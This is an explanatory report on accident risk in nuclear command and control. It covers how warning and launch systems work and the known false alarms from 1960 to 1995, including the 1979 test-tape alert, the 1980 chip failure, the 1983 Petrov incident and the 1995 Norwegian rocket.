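# Accident risk in nuclear command and control, and whether smaller arsenals reduce it

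## How do nuclear warning and launch systems work, and how can they fail?

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states run such a system: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The two largest took shape in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow each feared that the other might destroy its missiles and leaders in one surprise attack. Since then, sensors and computers have reported missiles that did not exist, and aircraft carrying nuclear bombs have crashed and burned. None of these episodes has ended in a nuclear explosion. People disagree about whether this is due more to good engineering or to luck, and about whether having fewer weapons, the remedy many suggest first, would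 reduce the risk.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, meaning armed forces could use them, in many cases after some preparation. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

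| State | On missiles or at operational bases | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

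Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert, ready for use at short notice. Nearly all were Russian or American, and a few were French or British.

The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the Federation of American Scientists' running tally. The total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, mostly during the 1990s. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, and New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, expired that February. All these numbers are estimates, and some are less certain than others. The American figure is based on official disclosures up to 2023. The North Korean figure is a judgment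 about how many bombs the country has assembled from material that might be enough for 90.

### From a heat plume to a launch order

Infrared sensors on American satellites are the first to detect a ballistic missile launch, picking up the heat of a large rocket engine's plume almost as soon as the engine lights. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), ground stations immediately send the data to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, a joint American and Canadian body; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Five large radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles and would next detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after its launch.

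The satellite detects heat and the radar tracks a solid object, so a natural phenomenon that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. Engineers call this cross-check dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated a run of false alerts, shows why this check is needed. The senators explained that various sources in the atmosphere and on the ground produce infrared signals resembling a missile's, and that a detector insensitive enough to ignore them all might also miss a real launch. The Air Force therefore accepted a steady stream of doubtful signals and relied on people to evaluate them.

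In 1980 the sorting ran through three levels of conference call:

- **Missile display conference.** Duty officers at four command posts compared what their screens showed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* has NORAD's duty director contacting sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened the line. The call ended when NORAD's commander judged that there was or was not a threat to North America.
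- **Threat assessment conference.** If a threat seemed possible, more senior people joined, among them the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could also begin to act, by ordering steps to help forces survive.
- **Missile attack conference.** If the threat persisted, the call took in all the senior officials, including the president.

Higher-level conferences were much rarer than routine ones. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 over detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 over possible threats. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences across 1979 and 1980, one over a real Soviet training launch and the others over false data or a misread object in orbit. No one had ever convened a missile attack conference. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler still knew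 of none in the United States when they published *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* in 2013, although NORAD had stopped releasing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s.

Former officials told Knight-Boyle that the present system works similarly, though the names have changed. An emergency conference starts at lower levels, adds more senior people as the evidence firms up, and becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference" once the president wants to discuss striking. If a massive surprise attack appeared to be under way, however, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer at the Pentagon would probably bring in the president immediately, so fewer people would check the warning in the case where an error would do the most harm.

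The president alone then decides whether to launch, and may consult advisers but needs no one's consent. A military aide carries a briefcase with a book of prepared strike options. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card, which serves only to prove identity. The Pentagon center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Missile crews check the message against codes in a locked safe. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and launching takes the votes of two crews, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. No one can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

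False data can also arise inside the network. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that random faults in computers and communications produced false data perhaps two or three times a year. In June 1980 a failed circuit caused such an alarm, and officers recognized it as false partly because their direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing. Newer technology creates other ambiguities. Knight-Boyle points out that warning systems cannot tell whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that a hypersonic glide vehicle can change course, which hides its target. The old command networks were largely safe from hackers because they were not connected to the internet, but modernization is eroding that protection. Artificial intelligence is also used in these systems, though Kristensen and Korda assume that it is used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather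 than for launch authority or crisis decisions.

### How much time is left

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast takes about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

Radar confirmation of an ICBM arrives around minute ten. The Pentagon needs about a minute to send a launch order, and the crews need about two to fire. That leaves some 17 minutes in which officers must judge the data, find the president, explain the options and take down an authenticated decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. American submarines are slower to fire, taking 12 minutes according to the Nuclear Threat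 Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* and about 15 according to Knight-Boyle. They matter less to the deadline because an attacker cannot readily find a submarine at sea, so its crew can wait.

A submarine attack could leave leaders little or no time to decide how to respond. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that one night in October 1979, a radar reported a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and the White House aide who took the call was left to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Barrett and colleagues used earlier analysts' estimates of decision time in their model of false alarms. The best guess was that Russian leaders facing an apparent ICBM attack would have 16 minutes if they acted on one type of sensor and 11 if they waited for two.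 If the missile came from a nearby submarine and they waited for two, they would have effectively no time.

A crisis may also reduce the evidence needed to conclude that an attack is under way. According to Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command cited by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and warnings from any two of the three justified high confidence in an attack. In a severe enough crisis, strategic intelligence would already count as one warning, so a single false signal from satellites or radars could be enough to produce high confidence.

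### Launch on warning, launch under attack and riding out

The deadline applies only to a government that intends to launch before the attack is over. *Launch on warning* means launching on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. *Launch under attack*, as used here, means launching after the first explosions while the attack is still arriving. *Riding out an attack* means absorbing it and then retaliating with the forces that survive. American writers often define these terms differently. Barrett and colleagues use launch on warning for a launch after one of two types of sensor has detected an attack, and launch under attack for a launch after both have. In either case, the missiles could be launched before anything had exploded. They assume that both countries require detection by both types of sensor in calm periods and by only one in a crisis, but acknowledge that analysts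 disagree about actual practice and that governments may deliberately keep it uncertain.

Riding out an attack gives leaders far more time and makes a response to a false alarm much less likely, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. Leaders would learn that a warning was false when no missiles landed. In a real attack, however, the country would suffer nuclear explosions on its own soil before responding and lose much of the force it could have used to retaliate. The Arms Control Association lists silo-based missiles, bombers in their normal peacetime posture and the command system as acutely vulnerable.

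Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, argues that prompt launch is unnecessary because a large part of both the American and the Russian forces would survive even a massive attack and could still devastate the attacker. This is persuasive for warheads, especially those at sea, but less so for the president, the command posts and the radio links, without which surviving warheads may never receive an order. Blair thought this weakness was decisive. Lewis (2007), in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*, reports that American policy is not to rely on launch on warning, but that Blair believed the vulnerability of the command system pushes the United States toward it in practice. Blair described the result as "going to war by checklist". Congress was concerned enough to order a study of ways to give the president more time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried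 out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

### The Soviet and Russian sequence

Soviet planners faced the same problem but solved it differently. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest account. In the late 1960s a high-level commission considered launch on warning and rejected it in favor of riding out an attack, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far forward of its own territory, so confirmation of an attack would have come too late to be much use.

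The procedure that followed split the decision in two. In peacetime the Soviet system physically could not carry a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm and the General Staff validated it, the duty officer set up a secure call that probably had to include the top political leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they used their briefcase terminals to send a *preliminary command*, which connected the channels needed to carry a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leadership could order a strike only after that confirmation, and could still choose not to. One former official told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have dismissed a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

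The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to issue the launch order in case the leaders were killed. The post could do so if there had been nuclear explosions and both the leadership and the central post had fallen silent. One channel for that order, Perimeter, used special rockets to transmit it directly to the silos. Officials in the 1980s discussed making the response automatic, the "Dead Hand" of popular accounts, but documents from the period indicate that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated automatically.

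In the early 1980s the Soviet Union shifted towards launch under attack, hardening its forces so that missiles could leave their silos while neighboring silos were being hit. The trigger for launch was still explosions, and planners could wait for them because they needed the surviving weapons to destroy relatively few targets. In one document, 15 percent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack and to be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

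On Podvig's account, a false alarm in Moscow was less likely to lead to a launch than one in Washington. It could have produced a preliminary command, but the sequence should have stopped there because no explosions would have followed. Podvig draws largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and concedes that today's procedure may differ. In 2020 Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". Podvig suspects that the wording is meant partly to unsettle an attacker, and that the old procedure survives because the reasons for it still hold. Blair and Kimball both treat Russia and the United States as alike in their readiness to fire before any explosion, and Barrett and colleagues make the same assumption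 in their model. Podvig's evidence on the Soviet period is more specific than theirs, but nobody outside the Russian government can establish whether the old procedure is still in use.

China, which long kept warheads and missiles apart, may be moving towards faster launch. Kristensen and Korda report the Pentagon's assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command center in three to four minutes. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, though no public evidence shows that they carry nuclear warheads. China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

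### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the proper authority orders its use, even if the capital has been destroyed, and must never work otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never problem. Most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. For example, requiring a code from headquarters keeps a rogue crew from using a weapon, but it also makes the weapon useless if headquarters is destroyed.

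American presidents at first put more weight on ensuring that nuclear weapons could always be used when needed than on preventing unauthorized use. Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use them against a major attack if there was no time or means to reach the president. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Until 1968, Knight-Boyle recounts, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Johnson rewrote those orders, and later administrations withdrew the remaining permissions, the last formal one apparently in 1992. Better warning and communications made these changes possible.

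The technical counterpart is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a weapon so that nobody can arm it without the right code. The codes that unlock American ICBMs and their warheads arrive in the launch message, so a crew acting alone would not have them. Submarines were the last to get coded controls, because their crews might lose contact with headquarters in a nuclear war. The Pentagon did not finish fitting a coded control device to all its submarine missiles until 1997, and before then a crew cut off from command retained some technical ability to launch.

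The Soviet Union adopted such locks much later. At first it relied on custody, with a separate directorate of the defense ministry storing the warheads and bringing them to the missiles only on orders from above. In the second half of the 1960s, warheads were installed on missiles in silos, and the missile crews took custody of them. The designers of the new command system then aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But Blair, writing about both countries, argued that the actual level of protection "defies precise estimation" because the systems and the threats to them are so complex, and added that inspections routinely found serious deficiencies.

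Coded locks leave one danger untouched. If leaders believe a false alarm and order a launch, the correct codes go out with the order.

### Three kinds of accident

An *accidental detonation* is a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, caused by a fault, fire, crash or mishandling. In an *unauthorized launch*, people who have nuclear weapons launch them without the authority to do so. *Inadvertent nuclear war* begins when leaders order a launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack. Barrett and colleagues mainly distinguish the first two, in which a weapon explodes or is launched without direction from leaders, from the third, which can happen even if every lock and procedure works perfectly.

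Podvig thinks an accidental detonation would be grave but in most cases would probably not lead to further nuclear use, whereas a false alarm could start the chain of decisions that ends in a full exchange. However, an accidental detonation during a crisis could itself cause a false alarm, because it might look like the start of an attack and would provide the kind of confirmation that Soviet procedure required.

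Arsenal cuts affect these risks differently. The chance of an accidental detonation should depend on how many weapons are stored, moved and loaded, and the chance of an unauthorized launch on how many crews control armed missiles. The chance of inadvertent war depends more on sensors, flight times and launch posture, which don't change just because a stockpile shrinks. Scrapping a retired warhead, for example, leaves one fewer warhead to guard and transport but doesn't affect the missiles on alert.

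## Which early-warning false alarms are known, and how close did they come to a launch?

A false alarm becomes dangerous when it reaches people who can order a launch. In the United States, it would have to pass from duty officers through two levels of conference call to the president. In the Soviet Union, it had to pass through the General Staff to the political leaders, who would normally have waited for explosions before ordering a launch. Several alarms got partway through this process, but none is publicly known to have led to a missile attack conference in Washington or a preliminary command in Moscow.

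| Date | Origin of the alarm | Highest level it reached |
|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | NORAD |
| Mid-1970s | Fault that sent out an alert order | About 30 Soviet missile command centers |
| January 1978 | Training data at a Soviet radar | Soviet General Staff |
| 3 October 1979 | Rocket body falling from orbit | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data on live displays | Threat assessment conference |
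| March 1980 | Real Soviet training launch | Threat assessment conference |
| 3 June 1980 | Failed computer chip | Threat assessment conference |
| 6 June 1980 | Failed computer chip | Missile display conference |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellite software | Soviet General Staff, apparently |
| 25 January 1995 | Norwegian research rocket | A command center in Moscow; the president's part is in dispute |

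Alarms also sounded during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when officers had more reason to believe them. False alerts to the public can cause panic, but officers use satellites and radars, not phone alerts, to assess an attack. In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee sent a message to phones across the islands warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction.

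### What the conference counts measure

According to NORAD's figures, American officers convened between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, or about one to five a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. A display conference was only the first call among duty officers. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as part of a routine that the warning system repeated whenever a foreign country launched a missile. The Soviet Union regularly launched missiles for tests and crew training, so there were many calls even when every sensor worked correctly.

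These figures exclude the far more numerous calls that NORAD labeled routine because the event was neither threatening nor ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater found that each routine call followed either a real physical signal or a change in a sensor's position or settings that might produce odd readings.

The counts are little guide to computer faults, because before June 1980 nobody kept a record of the false data that NORAD's own machines generated. Those machines caused the most serious American alarms of the period. A rise in the number of conferences may reflect only more Soviet launches. The number of alarms that went beyond the duty officers is more informative, and the four threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater reported all fell within nine months. After the second, Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts were "not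 a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing. His memo is among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

### Real objects, wrongly identified

In October 1960 the new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. A computer that isn't programmed to handle such late echoes can match one to a later pulse and place the object far too close. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive. They had no working warning satellites to check it against, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made a Soviet attack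 hard to believe. Engineers then adjusted the system to reject lunar echoes.

On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The alarm prompted a four o'clock call to Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the radar had predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the coast and that NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system. (The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) The Pentagon's duty officer considered a higher-level call with Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. A few weeks earlier another radar had reported a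 track with equally high confidence, and that object was also falling from orbit.

Both radars had correctly tracked something real, but it was misidentified. "High confidence" in the equipment did not help establish what it was. Odom took comfort that the White House switchboard could have connected the president instantly. But he added that Carter would have had only uncertain data, on which nobody could have made a confident decision.

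The March 1980 alarm involved a real missile. A Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles in training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, which was not unusual. But the projected danger area of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. NORAD and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference and then ended it.

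### The test attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the pattern as an all-out attack designed to destroy command centers, nuclear-armed bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Nebraska headquarters that then controlled the bombers and ICBMs. The system also sent such warnings automatically to command centers in Canada and Britain.

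Technicians were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation moved into the live warning display in a way nobody could explain. The press reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. In a March 1980 letter, General James Hartinger, the commander at the time, left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

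The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard.

Accounts disagree about whether the alarm also reached the nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force, in an explanation that Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. On the question of formal orders, Brown's version deserves more weight than the later ones, even though he had an interest in playing the episode down,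 because he was writing a top-secret memo within two weeks of the event for a reader who could have checked it. He might not have counted a preliminary warning to missile crews as a change of alert.

Direct feeds from the sensors exposed the error. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute inconsistencies that a real mass attack would not have produced. NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Brown said it took less than six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. Eight minutes is about half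 the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine.

Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall, because people had overridden the computer. But Carter wrote on Brown's memo, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately," according to the State Department's Office of the Historian in *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that Brown's account made it impossible to work out what had happened.

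The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter on 14 November that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had known nothing about it. Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable and that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman thought the reply gratuitously insulting. The Soviet embassy answered that Moscow had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a quarrel.

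Brown banned any connection between the test computer and the main system without advance warning to everyone concerned. NORAD had in fact asked earlier for a separate computer to run tests on, but there had been no money for it. After the alarm the approvals for a separate test site took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, Hart and Goldwater found, and the site began working on 29 September 1980. The trouble went beyond testing. The General Accounting Office, the auditor that works for Congress, was among those who doubted that the Pentagon's worldwide command computer system had the capacity NORAD needed. In 1981 it published an audit with the title *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*

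### The failed chip of June 1980

In June the command posts saw numbers that made no sense and differed from one post to the next, whereas in November they had all seen the same plausible attack.

NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the device that assembled these messages apparently began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff saw nothing wrong, and they had no way of seeing what they were sending to the other command posts.

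Brown described the sequence of events to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000 for about six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began an investigation.

The next alarm lasted half an hour. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes, SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. He could do this on ambiguous data to help the planes escape. The screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard. Six minutes after the first signal, SAC's screen showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, 200 missiles appeared at the Pentagon,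 whose duty officer opened a display conference. Shortly afterwards, the screens listed 220 ICBMs as having already hit.

By then all four command posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each post was looking at something different. The Pentagon's duty officer nonetheless raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference itself triggered survival measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because of it, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The president's command aircraft near Washington had taxied into position for takeoff before an officer told it to hold, according to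 the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. Engineers had installed a software change to catch a repeat, but it failed. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the alternate post's showed 2,020. SAC's crews started their engines again, three days after the computer was found to be producing false data. NORAD rejected the data almost immediately, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time officers kept the call below the level of a threat assessment conference.

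The chip probably caused the false alarm but may not fully explain it. Engineers ruled out tarnish on its pins and blamed the chip itself. But in July, Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests. Random 2s also cannot explain a display of 9,000 missiles or of six.

The repairs did not depend on that diagnosis. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and installed a display that showed its staff what they were transmitting. It changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning with the numbers left blank, and added checks that outgoing messages matched what had gone into the system. A new permanent voice line let the command posts tell one another directly that a display was false. According to NORAD talking points published by the National Security Archive, SAC would now hold its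 forces back until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. The Joint Chiefs also issued instructions twice that month limiting the movement of forces in response to computer-generated data, according to a Pacific Command history from the same archive.

Officials insisted that war had never been close. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to starting one. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that the computer was only a burglar alarm and played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. In a memo released by the National Security Archive, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer information would lead to irretrievable action.

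This is a fair judgment of those two days, when the sensors detected no launches, the numbers were absurd, and nobody convened the conference that would have brought in the president, but it is less convincing as an assurance about future faults. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, points out that the same error could have been more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had been under way or if relations with Moscow had been close to breaking. In the first case the sensors would have detected real launches, and in the second the officers might have been readier to believe the screen. Reporters also asked whether Soviet duty officers could see the American alert measures and respond with their own. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said he hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

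In private, Brown called the situation very serious and said the alarms had weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that officers used to false alarms would ignore a real one. Odom wanted an outside inquiry and argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problem alone. He thought the deeper remedy was a command system that could survive a large attack, so that a president could choose when to respond instead of having only the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning allowed.

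### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these months comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA and the Pentagon. According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure that Strategic Air Command was getting its planes off the ground. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

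Gates added that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, so the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

Gates's account fits the June alarm better than the November one. The November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a newspaper story listed as NTI's, also puts it in the morning. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted 32 minutes, long enough for three phone calls, while officers settled the November one in six or eight minutes. Gates's figures of 250 and 2,200 are also closer to June's 200 and 2,020 than to November's 1,400. Odom did listen in on the June conference call, and the National Security Archive quotes him on 3 June: "I monitored the call last night – eerie". Gates seems to have described the June alarm but given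 the cause of the November one.

The date is therefore probably 3 June 1980, but the details rest on Gates's account of what Brzezinski told him. Brzezinski (1980), in *Missile Warning Incident*, wrote to Carter about the alarm within days but did not mention a night call. If the story is right in outline, it adds to the official version that Brzezinski still thought the attack was real and was about to wake the president, although officers at the command posts had recognized the data as false within minutes.

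### Soviet alarms before 1983

Much less is known about the Soviet side, where there are almost no documents on accidents and false alarms. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious cases have become public.

On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a Soviet warning radar in the Far East. To show how it worked, the unit's commander ran the operational computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data depicted a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The headquarters of the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer treated an American missile trajectory that operators used for calibration as real. Neither alarm started the launch procedure. The first closely resembles NORAD's 1979 accident,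 in which simulated data also got into a live system, and Moscow's experience of it may partly explain Brezhnev's irritation.

In the mid-1970s a technical malfunction automatically ordered the command centers of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, to go on combat alert. Of roughly 30 centers, only one, a division headquarters, obeyed and put its unit on alert. The others recognized the mistake and did nothing, which departed from standard procedure. The order would have raised readiness but could not have launched a missile, so Podvig doesn't count the episode as a true accident. It is encouraging that so many officers used their judgment, but a force in which nearly all headquarters will ignore an order they find implausible might also hesitate over a genuine one, and planners who worry about that have a reason to take such discretion away.

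### September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer for the Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. The satellites had been formally in service for only nine months. A few minutes later the computer reported several more launches, enough to raise the warning to "missile attack". At Serpukhov-15, the satellite command center in the Kaluga region, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false.

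Petrov later explained that he thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, and that he did not believe the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. A high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks the usual account, in which Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. The first alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, with Petrov's assessment following by the same route, so he could not have blocked it. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and officers knew that the system was unreliable. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone at the higher centers was preparing to treat this alarm as an attack, and he concludes that they would probably have recognized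 it as false without Petrov. If they had believed it, the most serious step they could have taken was to issue the preliminary command, which could not launch anything by itself.

The best counterargument starts from Podvig's own caveats. He accepts that a false alarm is considerably more dangerous in a period as tense as the fall of 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and NATO's Able Archer exercise was six weeks away. He also says that the equipment allowed a launch on warning alone, although procedure did not call for one. The Soviet Union was then moving toward launch under attack, which gave early warning a larger role than in the 1970s. A preliminary command also carried some risk, because it gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. Hardly any documents are available, so the lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting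 doesn't prove much.

These points make the risk harder to dismiss, but they don't show that the popular version is right. For the alarm to end in a Soviet strike, the higher centers would have had to believe that an attack by only a few missiles was real, and the leadership would have had to agree. Then either nuclear weapons would have had to explode on Soviet soil, or the leaders would have had to abandon a procedure built around waiting for such explosions. Podvig's case is strong on that last step but weaker on how the General Staff would have interpreted a report from Petrov that the attack was real, because nobody has a record of their thinking that night.

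The warning system failed so often that operators doubted it, and Podvig lists this record of failures among the things that reduced the danger. A more reliable system gives fewer false alarms, but its operators may be more likely to believe the ones that remain. It is unknown whether the Soviet military learned anything more general from 1983 than how to correct the software.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

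On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, which put it in view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula. By all indications the radar raised an alarm, and news of the launch seems to have reached a command center in Moscow.

Norway had given notice of the launch. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps never reached the early-warning command center either. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

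The incident is famous because Russian president Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the terminal in his nuclear briefcase to speak to his commanders during the alarm. Many accounts treat this as the only time a leader has used the briefcase in a real alert. Podvig doubts that it happened. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The first news reports were also unreliable. Interfax quoted a defense ministry source as saying that Russian missile defenses had shot the rocket down, but Russia had none in the area, and the agency withdrew the story within about an hour.

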